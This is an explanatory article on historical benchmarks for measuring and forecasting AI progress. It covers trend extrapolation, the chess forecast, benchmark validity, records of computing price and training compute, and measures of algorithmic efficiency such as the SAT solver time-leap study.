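# Historical benchmarks for measuring and forecasting AI progress and its impact

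## What a historical benchmark is and what makes one usable

A historical benchmark is a measured past level or rate of change against which people compare later progress. In artificial intelligence (AI), the usual benchmarks are rates, such as how fast the price of computation has fallen, how fast test scores have risen, and how quickly firms have adopted the technology. People use a past rate to judge whether recent progress is fast or slow, and they extrapolate it to estimate when a future level will be reached. Researchers keep such records for computing hardware, for the software that runs on it (algorithms and models), and for AI's effects on society, such as changes in employment or recorded harms.

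In the general study of forecasting, an indicator is a quantity with a recorded past whose trend gives evidence about what is being forecast, such as the rating of the best chess program. A forecasting target is the event or quantity being forecast, such as a program beating the world champion in a match. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) points out that a target needs to be specific enough for people to settle afterwards whether it came true. Most early forecasts of AI had a much vaguer target, machine intelligence in general, for which nobody had a metric.

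A third term, the baseline window, is the span of past years from which a forecaster estimates the historical rate. A rate quoted without its window is hard to use, because the same record can give quite different rates over different periods.

### The other meaning of "benchmark"

Machine-learning researchers use "benchmark" differently, to mean a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, on which many groups test their systems. "Test suite" is a clearer name. A test suite can supply a historical benchmark once people have recorded scores on it for some years, since a single score gives no past rate to compare anything with.

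Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, trace benchmarking to Bell Labs around 1960, where two researchers, Highleyman and Kamentsky, had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits by hand and stored the resulting 1,800 characters on punch cards. Until then, each laboratory had tested its character-recognition method on its own samples. Bledsoe and Browning had reported 78.4% accuracy for their method, but when Highleyman and Kamentsky ran a copy of it on the shared set, it reached 19.6%. Highleyman then mailed the set to anyone who asked, and researchers adopted it as the standard, although he described it as an "unintended, incomplete, yet interesting, available and temporary standard".

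Historical records can have the same problem. If each group measured its scores on its own data, the scores are hardly comparable over time, and a rise from 20% to 78% could come entirely from easier handwriting.

### From a record to a forecast

The procedure has five steps.

1. **Choose a quantity.** The forecaster wants something that people have measured for a long time and that bears on the target. Gordon Moore, at Fairchild Semiconductor in the 1960s, tracked several candidates, among them cost per transistor, pins per chip and logic speed, before it became clear that the number of transistors per chip followed a smooth curve. There is a small trap here. Whoever picks the smoothest of many curves has partly picked for luck, and should expect the future to look somewhat rougher than the past.
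2. **Assemble the record.** Each data point needs a date, a unit and a traceable origin. This is less routine than it sounds: AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* reproduces a well-known graph of chess progress by the roboticist Hans Moravec and notes that the group could not find the sources of his numbers.
3. **Fit a rate over a stated window.**
4. **Have experts check it.** People who know the field can say whether the early and late data points measure the same thing, and whether something is about to break the trend. They can do this informally or in a structured exercise such as the Delphi study that Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran, in which participants answered in rounds and saw a summary of the group's answers in between.
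5. **Forecast.** The forecaster extends the fitted line to the level that stands for the target, reads off the date, and gives a range around it.

### Straight lines on a logarithmic scale

Many of the quantities in question grow by a roughly constant percentage each year. Plotted on an ordinary scale, such growth curves upward ever more steeply. Plotted on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis is a multiplication by the same factor, it becomes a straight line, and a straight line is easy to fit and to extend. The model is

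ln y = a + b·t

where y is the quantity, t the time in years, a the starting level and b the slope. With many data points, the standard method (least squares) picks the a and b that make the sum of the squared vertical gaps between points and line as small as possible. The doubling time, which is how long the quantity takes to double, follows from the slope:

doubling time = ln 2 / b = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

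with g the yearly growth as a fraction. Suppose a quantity stands at 100 in one year and at 800 six years later. The difference in logarithms is ln 8, or 2.08, so b is 2.08 / 6 = 0.347 a year, and the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.347 = 2 years. That is easy to confirm by hand, since 100 to 800 is three doublings in six years. The yearly growth comes to about 41%. For a quantity that falls, such as a price, the slope is negative and the same formula gives a halving time.

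*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) assembles a history of chess programs from 1957 to 2019. The computing power these programs used grew by an average of 38% a year, which gives a doubling time of 0.693 / ln 1.38, or about 2.2 years. The speed of Atlantic crossings grew much more slowly. According to Do the Math's *Ruthless Extrapolation*, it improved by about 1.2% a year for a few hundred years, a doubling time of about 58 years.

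The Atlantic record also shows how the method fails. Extended to the present, the trend line gives a crossing of 37 hours. No ship is that fast, and most travellers now fly and arrive the same day. The arithmetic was correct, but people cared about getting across, and they switched to a different technology with its own rate of improvement and its own limits.

A badly chosen time window can do comparable damage even when the technology doesn't change. Calling Bullshit, a course site on the misuse of data, revisits a forecast that fitted straight lines to men's and women's Olympic sprint times up to 2004 and predicted the year women would overtake men. Adding twelve more years of results barely changed the men's line, but three slower women's times flattened the women's line enough to move the predicted crossing by eighty-some years. Because the two lines converge slowly, a small change in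 either slope moves the crossing a long way. Any forecast of when a machine trend will reach a human level is sensitive in the same way, most of all when the gap closes slowly.

A trend may also bend. Growth at a constant percentage cannot last forever, and many technologies follow an S-shaped curve that steepens and then levels off. Knowing this is of limited help because it doesn't tell a forecaster when the bend will come. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) collects cases in which professional forecasters repeatedly put the bend too early, as in United Nations projections of birth rates, which kept falling, and official projections of solar power, which kept growing. Shipping speeds are an opposite case. Forecasters therefore need to justify either where they place a bend or why they expect the trend to continue.

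### The chess forecast

The best-known early success of the method concerns chess, and it worked partly because chess players had already built the measuring instrument. The Elo system, after its inventor Arpad Elo, gives every player a number on the basis of results against other rated players. The difference between two ratings predicts the score. As *Genetic Algorithms for Evolving Computer Chess Programs* (2017) sets it out, a player whose rating is higher by D points can expect a share W of the points, where

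W = 1 / (10^(−D/400) + 1)

For D = 200 this gives 0.76, or roughly three points out of four.

According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the Elo ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards in the first edition of their AI textbook in 1995, and extended the trend to predict that a program would surpass the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997. *Learning to Play* (2026) records this as the first time a computer had defeated a reigning champion in a match under standard tournament time controls. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had also extended the trend, in a 1990 book, and predicted nearly the same year.

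Specialists who relied on judgement did worse. David Levy, a chess master, asked participants in the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship when a program would defeat the human champion. A 2013 essay on AI forecasting by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gives their answers. One participant correctly said 1997, thirteen named years from 1992 to 1995, twenty-eight named years from 1998 to 2056 (eleven of these 2010 or later), and one said never. So 29 of 43 people who were building or running chess programs expected the event too late, although the programs' ratings had by then climbed steadily for two decades. More generally, GiveWell (2015) reports that Mullins's 2012 review of past technology forecasts found quantitative trend analyses typically more accurate than expert judgement.

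In chess too, good forecasting depended on having a trend to extend. In the late 1950s Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted a computer chess champion within ten years (discussed in Muehlhauser 2016, a study of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project). The earliest program in the 2022 chess history dates from 1957, so Simon had no record of progress to fit a trend to.

Chess programs gained an average of 37.6 Elo points a year from 1957 to 2019. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, which uses the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list, finds that ratings rose in a nearly straight line, with one notable jump in 2008 equal to about four years of ordinary progress. Computing power also grew at a steady pace, which plausibly explains the steady rise in ratings. In the 2022 history, a tenfold increase in computing power is associated with 242 more Elo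 points, and variation in computing power accounts for 88% of the variation in strength. The Deep Blue team had planned its hardware on a similar figure of 200 points per tenfold increase. But software improved over the same years, and a regression can't easily separate the effects of two things that rise together, so the 88% probably includes some of the effect of better software.

The chess line is straight on an ordinary scale, but the rating itself is logarithmic. Rearranging the formula gives W / (1 − W) = 10^(D/400), so every 400 points multiplies the ratio of points won to points lost by ten. A gain of 37.6 points a year therefore raises that ratio against a fixed opponent by about 24% a year, doubling it every 3.2 years. Chess programs improved linearly in rating and exponentially in this ratio. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) makes the general point that the shape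 of a curve depends on the unit, since taking logarithms turns an exponential metric into a linear one, and the step can be reversed. It argues that Elo is the natural unit in chess because the U.S. Chess Federation had long sorted human players into classes 200 points wide. A claim that AI progress "is exponential" needs a similar argument for its unit before it means much.

The forecast got the exact year right partly by luck. Beating Kasparov over six games is different from being the stronger player overall, and AI Impacts puts the year in which the highest machine rating passed the highest human rating at 2006, nine years later. That date is also uncertain. *Giraffe* (2015), which describes a chess program that learned by playing itself, explains that ratings are comparable only within one pool of players, and that computers and humans have played too few official games against each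 other to connect the two pools accurately. At 37.6 points a year, an error of 100 points in that connection moves the forecast date by nearly three years. The forecast also depends on which record of machine ratings is used. Moravec (1998) shows machines rising from 800 points in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, or about 46 points a year, well above the average in the later study. A forecast of "the second half of the 1990s or the decade after" would have been a fair reading of the evidence, and it would still have beaten most of Levy's respondents.

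### Four criteria for an indicator

Chess ratings describe players, but for most of what AI systems do, a forecaster also needs a comparable scale for tasks. If each unsolved task had a known difficulty score, the forecaster could track the systems' rising scores and predict when they would reach it. But a task's true difficulty can't be scored in advance, because the only direct way to measure it is to let systems attempt the task and see which succeed. Forecasters have to substitute some other property of the task, and a good substitute meets four criteria.

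- It is *measurable* before any AI system can do the task.
- It is *interpretable*: a person can look at a piece of real work outside the test suite and judge roughly where it falls on the scale.
- It is *stable in its trend*, so that the systems' progress along it has followed a regular path for long enough to extend.
- It is *sufficient*, or nearly so, to explain difficulty. Once the property is known, nothing else about the task should help much in predicting whether a system succeeds.

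Sufficiency is the hardest of the four to meet and the easiest to overlook. It requires that a task's true difficulty equal some function of the property plus a small random error. One can test this by comparing tasks with the same value of the property and checking whether systems fail more often on some recognisable kind, such as those with vague instructions. If they do, the property omits something that affects difficulty, and the forecast will depend on which tasks the builders of the test suite happened to collect.

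SWE-Lancer, a test suite from OpenAI, consists of real freelance programming jobs from the marketplace Upwork, each with the price that a client paid for the work. Price is easy to record and understand, but it correlates only weakly with how hard the jobs are for AI systems. Clients may pay more for urgent work, tedious work or a valuable result, none of which necessarily makes a job harder for an AI system. A forecaster therefore cannot predict when systems will handle the expensive jobs by plotting the prices of the jobs they complete and extending the line.

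Human working time, the basis of the "time horizon" measure, does better on the first three criteria, but there is dispute over whether it is sufficient on its own. One proposed remedy is to record several properties of each task (working time, labour cost, price) and fit them jointly. This would probably explain more of the difficulty, but the results would be somewhat harder to interpret, because people have an intuitive sense of how long a job takes but not of what a set of eight values means.

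A property can pass all four tests and still not be enough to forecast the target. MIRI's essay calls for a measure on which progress is predictable and a given level robustly implies that the thing being forecast has arrived. In 2013 its author knew of no such measure for human-level AI. If Anyone Builds It's *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI*, from the online supplement to a 2025 book on AI risk, makes the same objection, that people can often predict how high a line will be in a year or two without knowing which real-world outcome a given height will bring. In chess, the champion's rating gave the level to reach, but few other targets have a known level like this.

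### Validity, and what happens when people aim at the measure

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Test suites are often presented as measuring broad abilities. GLUE, a well-known suite for language models, has "General Language Understanding" in its name, but it consists of specific exercises such as recognising paraphrases. Orr and Kang cite a finding that over 70% of the datasets in prominent computer-vision papers came from other domains, so researchers were often measuring one task with data built for another.

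A benchmark can also become less valid over time. Goodhart's law holds that a measure loses its value as a measure once people make it a goal. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the observation about monetary policy in the 1970s. In machine learning, a benchmark can lose validity when models overfit, meaning they exploit statistical quirks of a dataset and then fail on simple problems from outside it. It can also lose validity when test questions leak into the training data. Orr and Kang mention a dataset commonly used to train language models that turned out to include evaluation examples from GLUE.

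A flaw that stays constant distorts a historical rate less than one that grows. If a measure always overstates the true quantity by the same factor, the whole line sits higher on a logarithmic scale, but its slope and the doubling time don't change. If the overstatement grows by 10% a year, because developers get better at the test faster than at the underlying skill, the fitted rate will be too fast by the same amount. Forecasters should worry most about measures that people have come to care about during the baseline window, whether for prestige, for sales or because a company's safety threshold refers to them.

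Making a measure a target can also make its trend steadier. After Moore's law proved a good predictor, the Semiconductor Industry Association wrote it into the industry's formal roadmap, and firms planned around it. That coordination may explain some of the trend's later regularity. If so, that regularity would last only as long as the industry was able and willing to keep to the plan.

### Hardware, software and society

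Each of the three kinds of record meets some criteria better than others. Hardware records are the longest and most regular, and nobody disputes their units, but they are the least directly related to most of what people want to measure or forecast. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge based a 1993 forecast of superhuman AI on hardware trends, and when he reprinted it in 2003 he conceded that sufficient hardware might arrive before the software problem was solved.

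Software progress is a closer comparison for AI progress, but it is harder to measure because it shows up only as the same result from less computing or a better result from the same amount. Chess gives some idea of the size of the effect. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second in 1997. In its November 2006 match against world champion Vladimir Kramnik, Deep Fritz examined 8 million a second on a single dual-core processor, and made up for the lower speed with better rules for deciding which lines of play to search deeply.

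Most people ultimately want to know about AI's societal impact, but the records of it are short. Forecasts have sometimes been used instead. For example, Frey and Osborne's estimate that 47% of jobs were susceptible to automation cannot serve as a historical benchmark, because it is a projection about coming decades and not a measurement of how quickly AI has replaced workers in the past.

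## Hardware: records of computing price and training compute

### What a computation has cost since 1850

The longest record of computing prices starts with people doing sums by hand. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus (2007) collected prices and speeds for 253 devices, from early calculating machines to the personal computers of 2006. He measured speed on standard tasks and compared it with cost. He would have preferred to track the price of a basket of tasks, weighted by how much people used each one, but nobody had recorded what people used their machines for.

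His unit comes from manual calculation. Someone who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds has, by definition, a computing power of one standard computation per second. A million standard computations therefore take that person a million seconds, or 278 hours, which Nordhaus prices at $458 in 2006 dollars. For a machine, the cost is roughly

cost per computation = [(0.10 + 0.10) × purchase price / 2,000 + running cost per hour] / (3,600 × computations per second)

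The two 0.10s are his assumed yearly interest and depreciation, and 2,000 is his assumed hours of use a year.

The evidence for the early figures is thin and sometimes odd. For clerks, Nordhaus used his own tests, estimates by Moravec, and a 1909 booklet from the Burroughs Adding Machine Company, in which a clerk needs nine minutes to add a column by hand and a minute and a half with a Burroughs machine. For the abacus, he used a 1946 Tokyo contest in which a Japanese champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator. Judging by the champion's speed, an abacus is about four and a half times as fast as manual calculation, but the lowest Japanese licence for abacus users required a speed only about 10% above manual calculation. Nordhaus found usable price and speed data for just 12 technologies from before 1940, and estimates for the same early machine can differ by a factor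 of three.

No single task was measured throughout the whole record, so Nordhaus joined several measures. Up to about 1944 he used the time for an addition. For the next three decades he used a formula that also took in memory, word length and input-output time, and for recent machines he used test suites of demanding programs. Each join could introduce error, so he checked the series by having a 1.7 GHz Dell computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications, and comparing the times directly with manual calculation. The Dell was 4.7 × 10^11 times as powerful as a person by the direct comparison, and 4.1 × 10^11 times by the joined series. That is a small discrepancy for a series that spans eleven powers of ten, although the check covers only arithmetic. Early machines couldn't have run most of today's programs at all, so Nordhaus thinks his series, if anything, understates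 the fall in price.

Between 1850 and 2006 the price of a computation fell by a factor of about 7 trillion, or 73 trillion relative to wages. Almost all of the fall came after an estimated break around 1944, when electronic machines began to replace mechanical ones. A regression gives a separate rate of decline for each decade after that, and the halving times below are converted from those rates.

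| Period | Fall in price per year (logarithmic) | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6%, not distinguishable from zero | over a century |
| 1945–1955 | 45% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 43% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 22% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 1.1 years |

A single rate for the whole period would be 19% a year, a halving time of 3.6 years. That is slower than the rate in any decade after the war and far faster than the rate before it, so it would be a poor basis for a forecast made in any of these years.

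Nordhaus's rates of decline are also well above official ones. From 1969 to 2004 the US government's price index for computers fell by 23% a year relative to prices in general, while his price of computing power fell by more than 50% a year. Part of the reason is that a computer contains much besides its processor. In late 2005 a Dell desktop cost $809 and the processor inside it $218, and the price of the rest (drives, ports, case, assembly) was falling more slowly. Similarly, one can price AI hardware as the chip alone or include the server and building around it.

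### Moravec's comparison with the brain

A price series has no natural finishing line. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, supplied one by estimating how much computing a brain does. He began with the retina, because engineers had written programs that do a similar job. The retina sends the brain about a million signals on edges and motion, refreshed about ten times a second. A robot-vision program needed around 100 instructions for each such detection, so matching the retina takes

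1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS

where MIPS means millions of instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS.

He then plotted the MIPS that $1,000 would buy, using 150 machines built between 1900 and 1997. The amount rose a thousandfold from 1900 to 1940 and a millionfold from 1940 to 1980, and by the late 1990s it seemed to be doubling every year. He extended the curve and expected a $1,000 machine with the power of a brain in the 2020s.

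The weak point is scaling by size, which assumes that the rest of the brain does as much useful computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. As a check, Moravec offers Deep Blue, which played chess with the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He finds it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, but this is a weak check because he has no separate measurement of that efficiency. Even so, with capacity doubling every year, the crossing would come only 3.3 years later if the brain needed ten times as much computing. A bigger uncertainty, which Vinge conceded, is that the hardware might arrive before the software.

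### Four choices that change the rate for AI chips

Most AI training now runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first designed to draw images, or on similar special-purpose chips. Their speed is usually measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a single addition or multiplication. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu published what became the standard price record for these chips at Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps databases of AI models and hardware. They combined two datasets covering 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, and found that FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72). They left out earlier chips because they couldn't verify the speeds and because those chips weren't built for general computing.

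Other studies report anything from about one year to more than four. Much of the spread comes from four choices.

**Number format.** A chip can store each number in 64, 32, 16, 8 or even 4 bits. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process, and they work well for AI training. For Nvidia's datacenter chips, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) estimates the doubling time of performance, without regard to price, at 1.44 years for 16-bit numbers, 1.69 for 32-bit, and between 2.06 and 3.79 for 64-bit, which matter more in scientific computing. Growth rates can mislead when a series changes format midway. "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, holds that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years, a doubling time of 1.08 years. According to the 2026 study, such figures compare 16-bit speeds on older chips with 4-bit speeds on newer ones, which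 nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. AI does benefit from the move to shorter numbers, but designers can't keep shortening them because few bits are left to remove.

**Peak or achieved speed.** Nearly all these records use theoretical peak speed. As AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* explains, manufacturers calculate this figure by multiplying each component's clock speed by the instructions it can perform per cycle, and real programs may run well below it. The two speeds can also grow at different rates, so peak speed can understate the growth in useful work. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' peak 8-bit capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

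**Purchase or rental price.** A chip's rental price covers electricity and buildings, which its purchase price leaves out. But rent also reflects the cloud company's profit and its guess about how long the chip will stay useful, so it can change while the hardware stays the same. Epoch AI's latest chip series uses purchase prices, and lists Nvidia's H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. After adjusting for inflation, a dollar spent on the same chip bought 25% more computing in 2025. For Google's and Amazon's own chips, which neither company was selling to outside customers, the series uses what the companies paid to have them made. This makes those chips look cheaper relative to Nvidia's, whose price includes Nvidia's profit margin. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, took cloud computing and new chip types into account and found that the cost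 of computation was still falling rapidly, though more slowly since the mid-2010s.

When Hobbhahn and Besiroglu kept only the 26 GPUs known to have trained notable AI systems, the doubling time fell to 2.07 years. When they kept only the best-value chips of each month, it rose to 2.95 years. They suspect that the faster rate partly reflects laboratories spending more over time to get top chips, and they recommend about 2.5 years as the underlying rate. That rate suits forecasts of what chipmakers will offer. The 2.07-year figure may be better for forecasting what AI developers will use, since changes in their buying habits are part of that forecast.

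### How the start date changes the doubling time

For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI's latest series divides the total peak performance of all AI chips sold by what buyers paid, so widely sold chips count for more. To compare number formats, it multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each number. Twice as many operations on numbers half as long therefore count as the same performance. The fitted growth in performance per dollar is 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), a doubling time of 1.7 years.

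The same line can be refit to the published quarterly figures from later starting points. The last row gives Epoch AI's own rate for the early part of the record.

| Window | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 to Q4 2025 | 49% | 1.7 years |
| Q1 2024 to Q4 2025 | 83% | 1.1 years |
| Q3 2024 to Q4 2025 | 97% | 1.0 years |
| 2023 to mid-2024 | 6% | 12 years |

These rows differ only in their dates. Through mid-2024, most of the money went to one generation of Nvidia chips, and value for money barely changed. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to the next generation, Blackwell. A window that starts just before the switch includes the jump but not the flat period before it, so it shows faster growth. The choice of window matters for forecasts because a tenfold improvement takes nearly six years at the first row's rate and under three and a half at the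 third's. The reported interval of 36% to 66% doesn't cover this difference, because it describes uncertainty within one window. A window spanning several whole chip generations would be safest, but three years of data cover little more than one.

### Clusters, power and total supply

Developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, so the size of the largest installations matters as much as the quality of each chip. In April 2025 Konstantin Pilz and colleagues reported in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the performance of leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months since 2019, while their power needs and hardware costs had doubled every year. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when the record was the equivalent of 80,000 H100 chips. By November 2026 the record was the equivalent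 of 1.5 million, at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The record for power at one site doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The two rates imply that these sites get about 40% more computing from each watt every year.

These records track the largest known site. Epoch AI estimates that its survey covers 44% of the world's AI computing, so an unlisted site could be larger. Unlike an average, the maximum can also depend entirely on one company's building schedule.

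Epoch AI tracks the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter. In January 2026 it estimated that this was doubling every seven months, based on growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*). By October its estimate was a doubling every nine months, or growth of 2.5 times a year. The two estimates don't by themselves show that growth slowed during 2026, because the later one starts in 2024 and so leaves out 2023, when sales grew roughly sixfold after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before the next generation of Nvidia chips.

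### Training compute

Training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, is the hardware measure closest to AI progress. Published estimates of its growth have changed considerably. In 2018 OpenAI's *AI and Compute* found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled roughly every three and a half months since 2012, or grown about elevenfold a year. In 2022 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues found a much slower rate, using a larger database covering 2010 to 2022. Epoch AI, which took over the database, puts the rate at about fourfold a year, a doubling every six months. Over five years, elevenfold annual growth multiplies compute by about 160,000 and fourfold growth by about 1,000, so a forecast that extended OpenAI's trend would soon have been far too high.

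Later estimates have changed much less. The same Epoch AI analysis recommended four- to fivefold a year as the baseline for future growth. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reported growth of 4.4-fold a year for notable models since 2010. The newest estimate, for frontier language models since 2020, is fivefold a year (90% interval four- to sixfold), a doubling every 5.2 months. These figures cover different models and years, so the small rise from fourfold to fivefold is not good evidence of acceleration.

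Training compute is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip and the length of the run. Epoch AI estimates that the length of training runs has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, and that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs can't keep lengthening for long. One that takes more than about nine months is probably a poor investment, because a developer who started later could use better chips and methods. On current trends, runs will reach that length around 2027. If they stopped lengthening and nothing else changed, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, and its doubling time would rise from 5.2 to 6.5 months.

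Cost also constrains training compute. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated that the cost of the most compute-intensive runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with the purchase price of chips spread over their useful life. Epoch AI's dashboard now gives 3.5-fold a year. At either rate, most of the growth in compute has come from higher spending rather than more compute per dollar.

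### Estimating what developers don't disclose

Many leading developers don't publish how much compute they used to train their models, so Epoch AI estimates it by trying a series of methods in order, from most to least precise.

The best estimates of training compute start from the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on. Training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or part of a word). Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the figure in Epoch AI's list. When the size or data is secret, compute can be estimated from the number of chips and the length of the run, as was done for GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25 operations). Sometimes only the cost is known. Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had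 cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", from which Epoch AI could estimate only a ninefold range, 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 operations.

When other methods fail, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, researchers fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute is known. They use the curve to find the compute that matches the model's score, then take the median across benchmarks. To test the method, they hid the known compute values one at a time and tried to recover them. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, while the actual figure was 1.0 × 10^24.

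When compute grows fivefold a year, a factor of 2.2 equals about six months of growth. An error of that size hardly matters for one model in the middle of a long series, but at the end it can change the slope of the trend line. If the last point of a five-year record were too high by that factor, a line drawn from the first point to the last would show 5.9-fold growth a year instead of fivefold.

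The method also fails for the newest models. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, score higher partly because they use more compute when answering, so their scores no longer indicate how much compute went into training. Better algorithms also let later models get more from the same compute, so the method would overestimate the size of their training runs. Epoch AI therefore gives no figure for OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and says only that each probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP. Even where the method works, its estimates are unsuitable for studying how scores depend on compute, because they already assume a relationship between the two.

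As a result, the record is weakest for frontier models. Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP stops in mid-2025, and the largest training run it knows of is xAI's Grok 4, released that July, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If compute had kept growing fivefold a year, the largest runs of late 2026 would use around 4 × 10^27 FLOP. No public estimate confirms or refutes this for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the models at the top of Epoch AI's capability ranking in September 2026. The fivefold rate therefore describes growth well up to 2025 but is an extrapolation after that. The missing models also aren't a random sample. If the companies that still disclose compute are training smaller models than those that don't, a trend line fitted to the disclosed figures will show a slowdown that didn't occur.

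Company-level figures fill part of the gap. In September 2026, Epoch AI began to estimate how much computing capacity five leading developers use for research, training and running their models (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). These estimates give an upper limit on the size of a training run, not its actual size, because the same chips also serve customers and run experiments.

### Inputs and capability

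Hardware records measure how much computing is available, which can differ from how much AI research uses. In the clearest case, from Moravec's own paper, the power of computers in general grew a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but the machines that ran AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS. AI researchers had begun with some of the largest computers of the day, then lost funding and spread what remained over more groups, so they used falling prices to buy cheaper machines rather than more powerful ones. A forecaster in 1990 with a perfect record of computing prices would have badly overestimated how much computing AI researchers had been using. Now, by contrast, Epoch AI points out that the top laboratories have been increasing their computing faster than the world as a whole, which they can do only until they hold most of it.

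Using more computing doesn't guarantee capability either. Grace (2015) calculated that by 2015, hardware matching Moravec's estimate for the brain cost about $3 an hour to run. No program could do a person's work on it. The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many test suites into one number, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI's estimate of training compute shows no matching jump. Much of the change came from how developers trained the models and how much computing the models used to answer, and a record of training compute captures little of either.

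Hardware records measure economic effects even less directly. Nordhaus estimates that the computing power available per hour of work in the United States rose from about one manual equivalent in the middle of the twentieth century to about 10^12 in 2005. He warns against inferring a similar gain in welfare, because people use computing for less valuable things as it gets cheaper. Computers, software and office equipment made up 0.1% of the country's capital stock in 1945 and only 2.3% in 2000, so for most of that period even very fast improvement in computing could add little to the whole economy.

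## Software: how much less compute the same result needs

Software progress has no direct measure like a chip's speed or price, so researchers fix a result, such as a test score, and track how the compute needed to reach it falls over time. They call this fall algorithmic progress, although the term covers every improvement apart from hardware, including better training data.

Effective compute combines the two kinds of progress. It is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since a reference year:

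effective compute = C × f

Here C is the number of operations a developer uses, and f is the number the reference year's methods would have needed for the same result, divided by C. A training run with ten times the operations of an older one, and methods three times as efficient, has 30 times the effective compute. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) argues that a good model of AI progress needs both factors, because they multiply and neither is negligible over long periods.

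The hard part is measuring f. Doing so directly means running the old methods at a size large enough to match the new result, which is expensive and rarely done. Researchers have instead rerun old software at smaller sizes or estimated f statistically from published records.

### Old solvers against new ones

In the cleanest design, researchers swap the hardware and the software separately. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) did this for satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. SAT suits this design because researchers have long held competitions between solvers, and the problem files have kept one format since 1993.

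One team consisted of three solvers from 1996 to 2003 running on a computer from 2019. The other consisted of three solvers from 2016 to 2019 running on a 1999 computer with a Pentium III processor. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 MB of memory for each of 200 problems. Fichte and colleagues also ran the old solvers on the old computer and the new solvers on the new one. The average numbers of problems solved were:

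| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

New software alone adds 41 solved problems, new hardware alone adds 27, and the two together add 138. The combined gain can't be split into fixed shares for software and hardware, because each adds more when combined with the other. Fichte and colleagues suspect that developers have tuned some recent solvers to recent machines. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 competition, solved 195 problems on the 2019 computer but only 77 on the 1999 one, fewer than a 2003 solver solved on the 2019 computer.

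Software's lead is small and depends on the counting method. If a team gets credit for every problem that at least one of its members solved, the teams tie at 124. The problems came from competitions in 2009 and 2012, and developers had often used them to tune solvers, which favours the new software. The memory limit and the exclusion of solvers that use many processors at once held back the new hardware.

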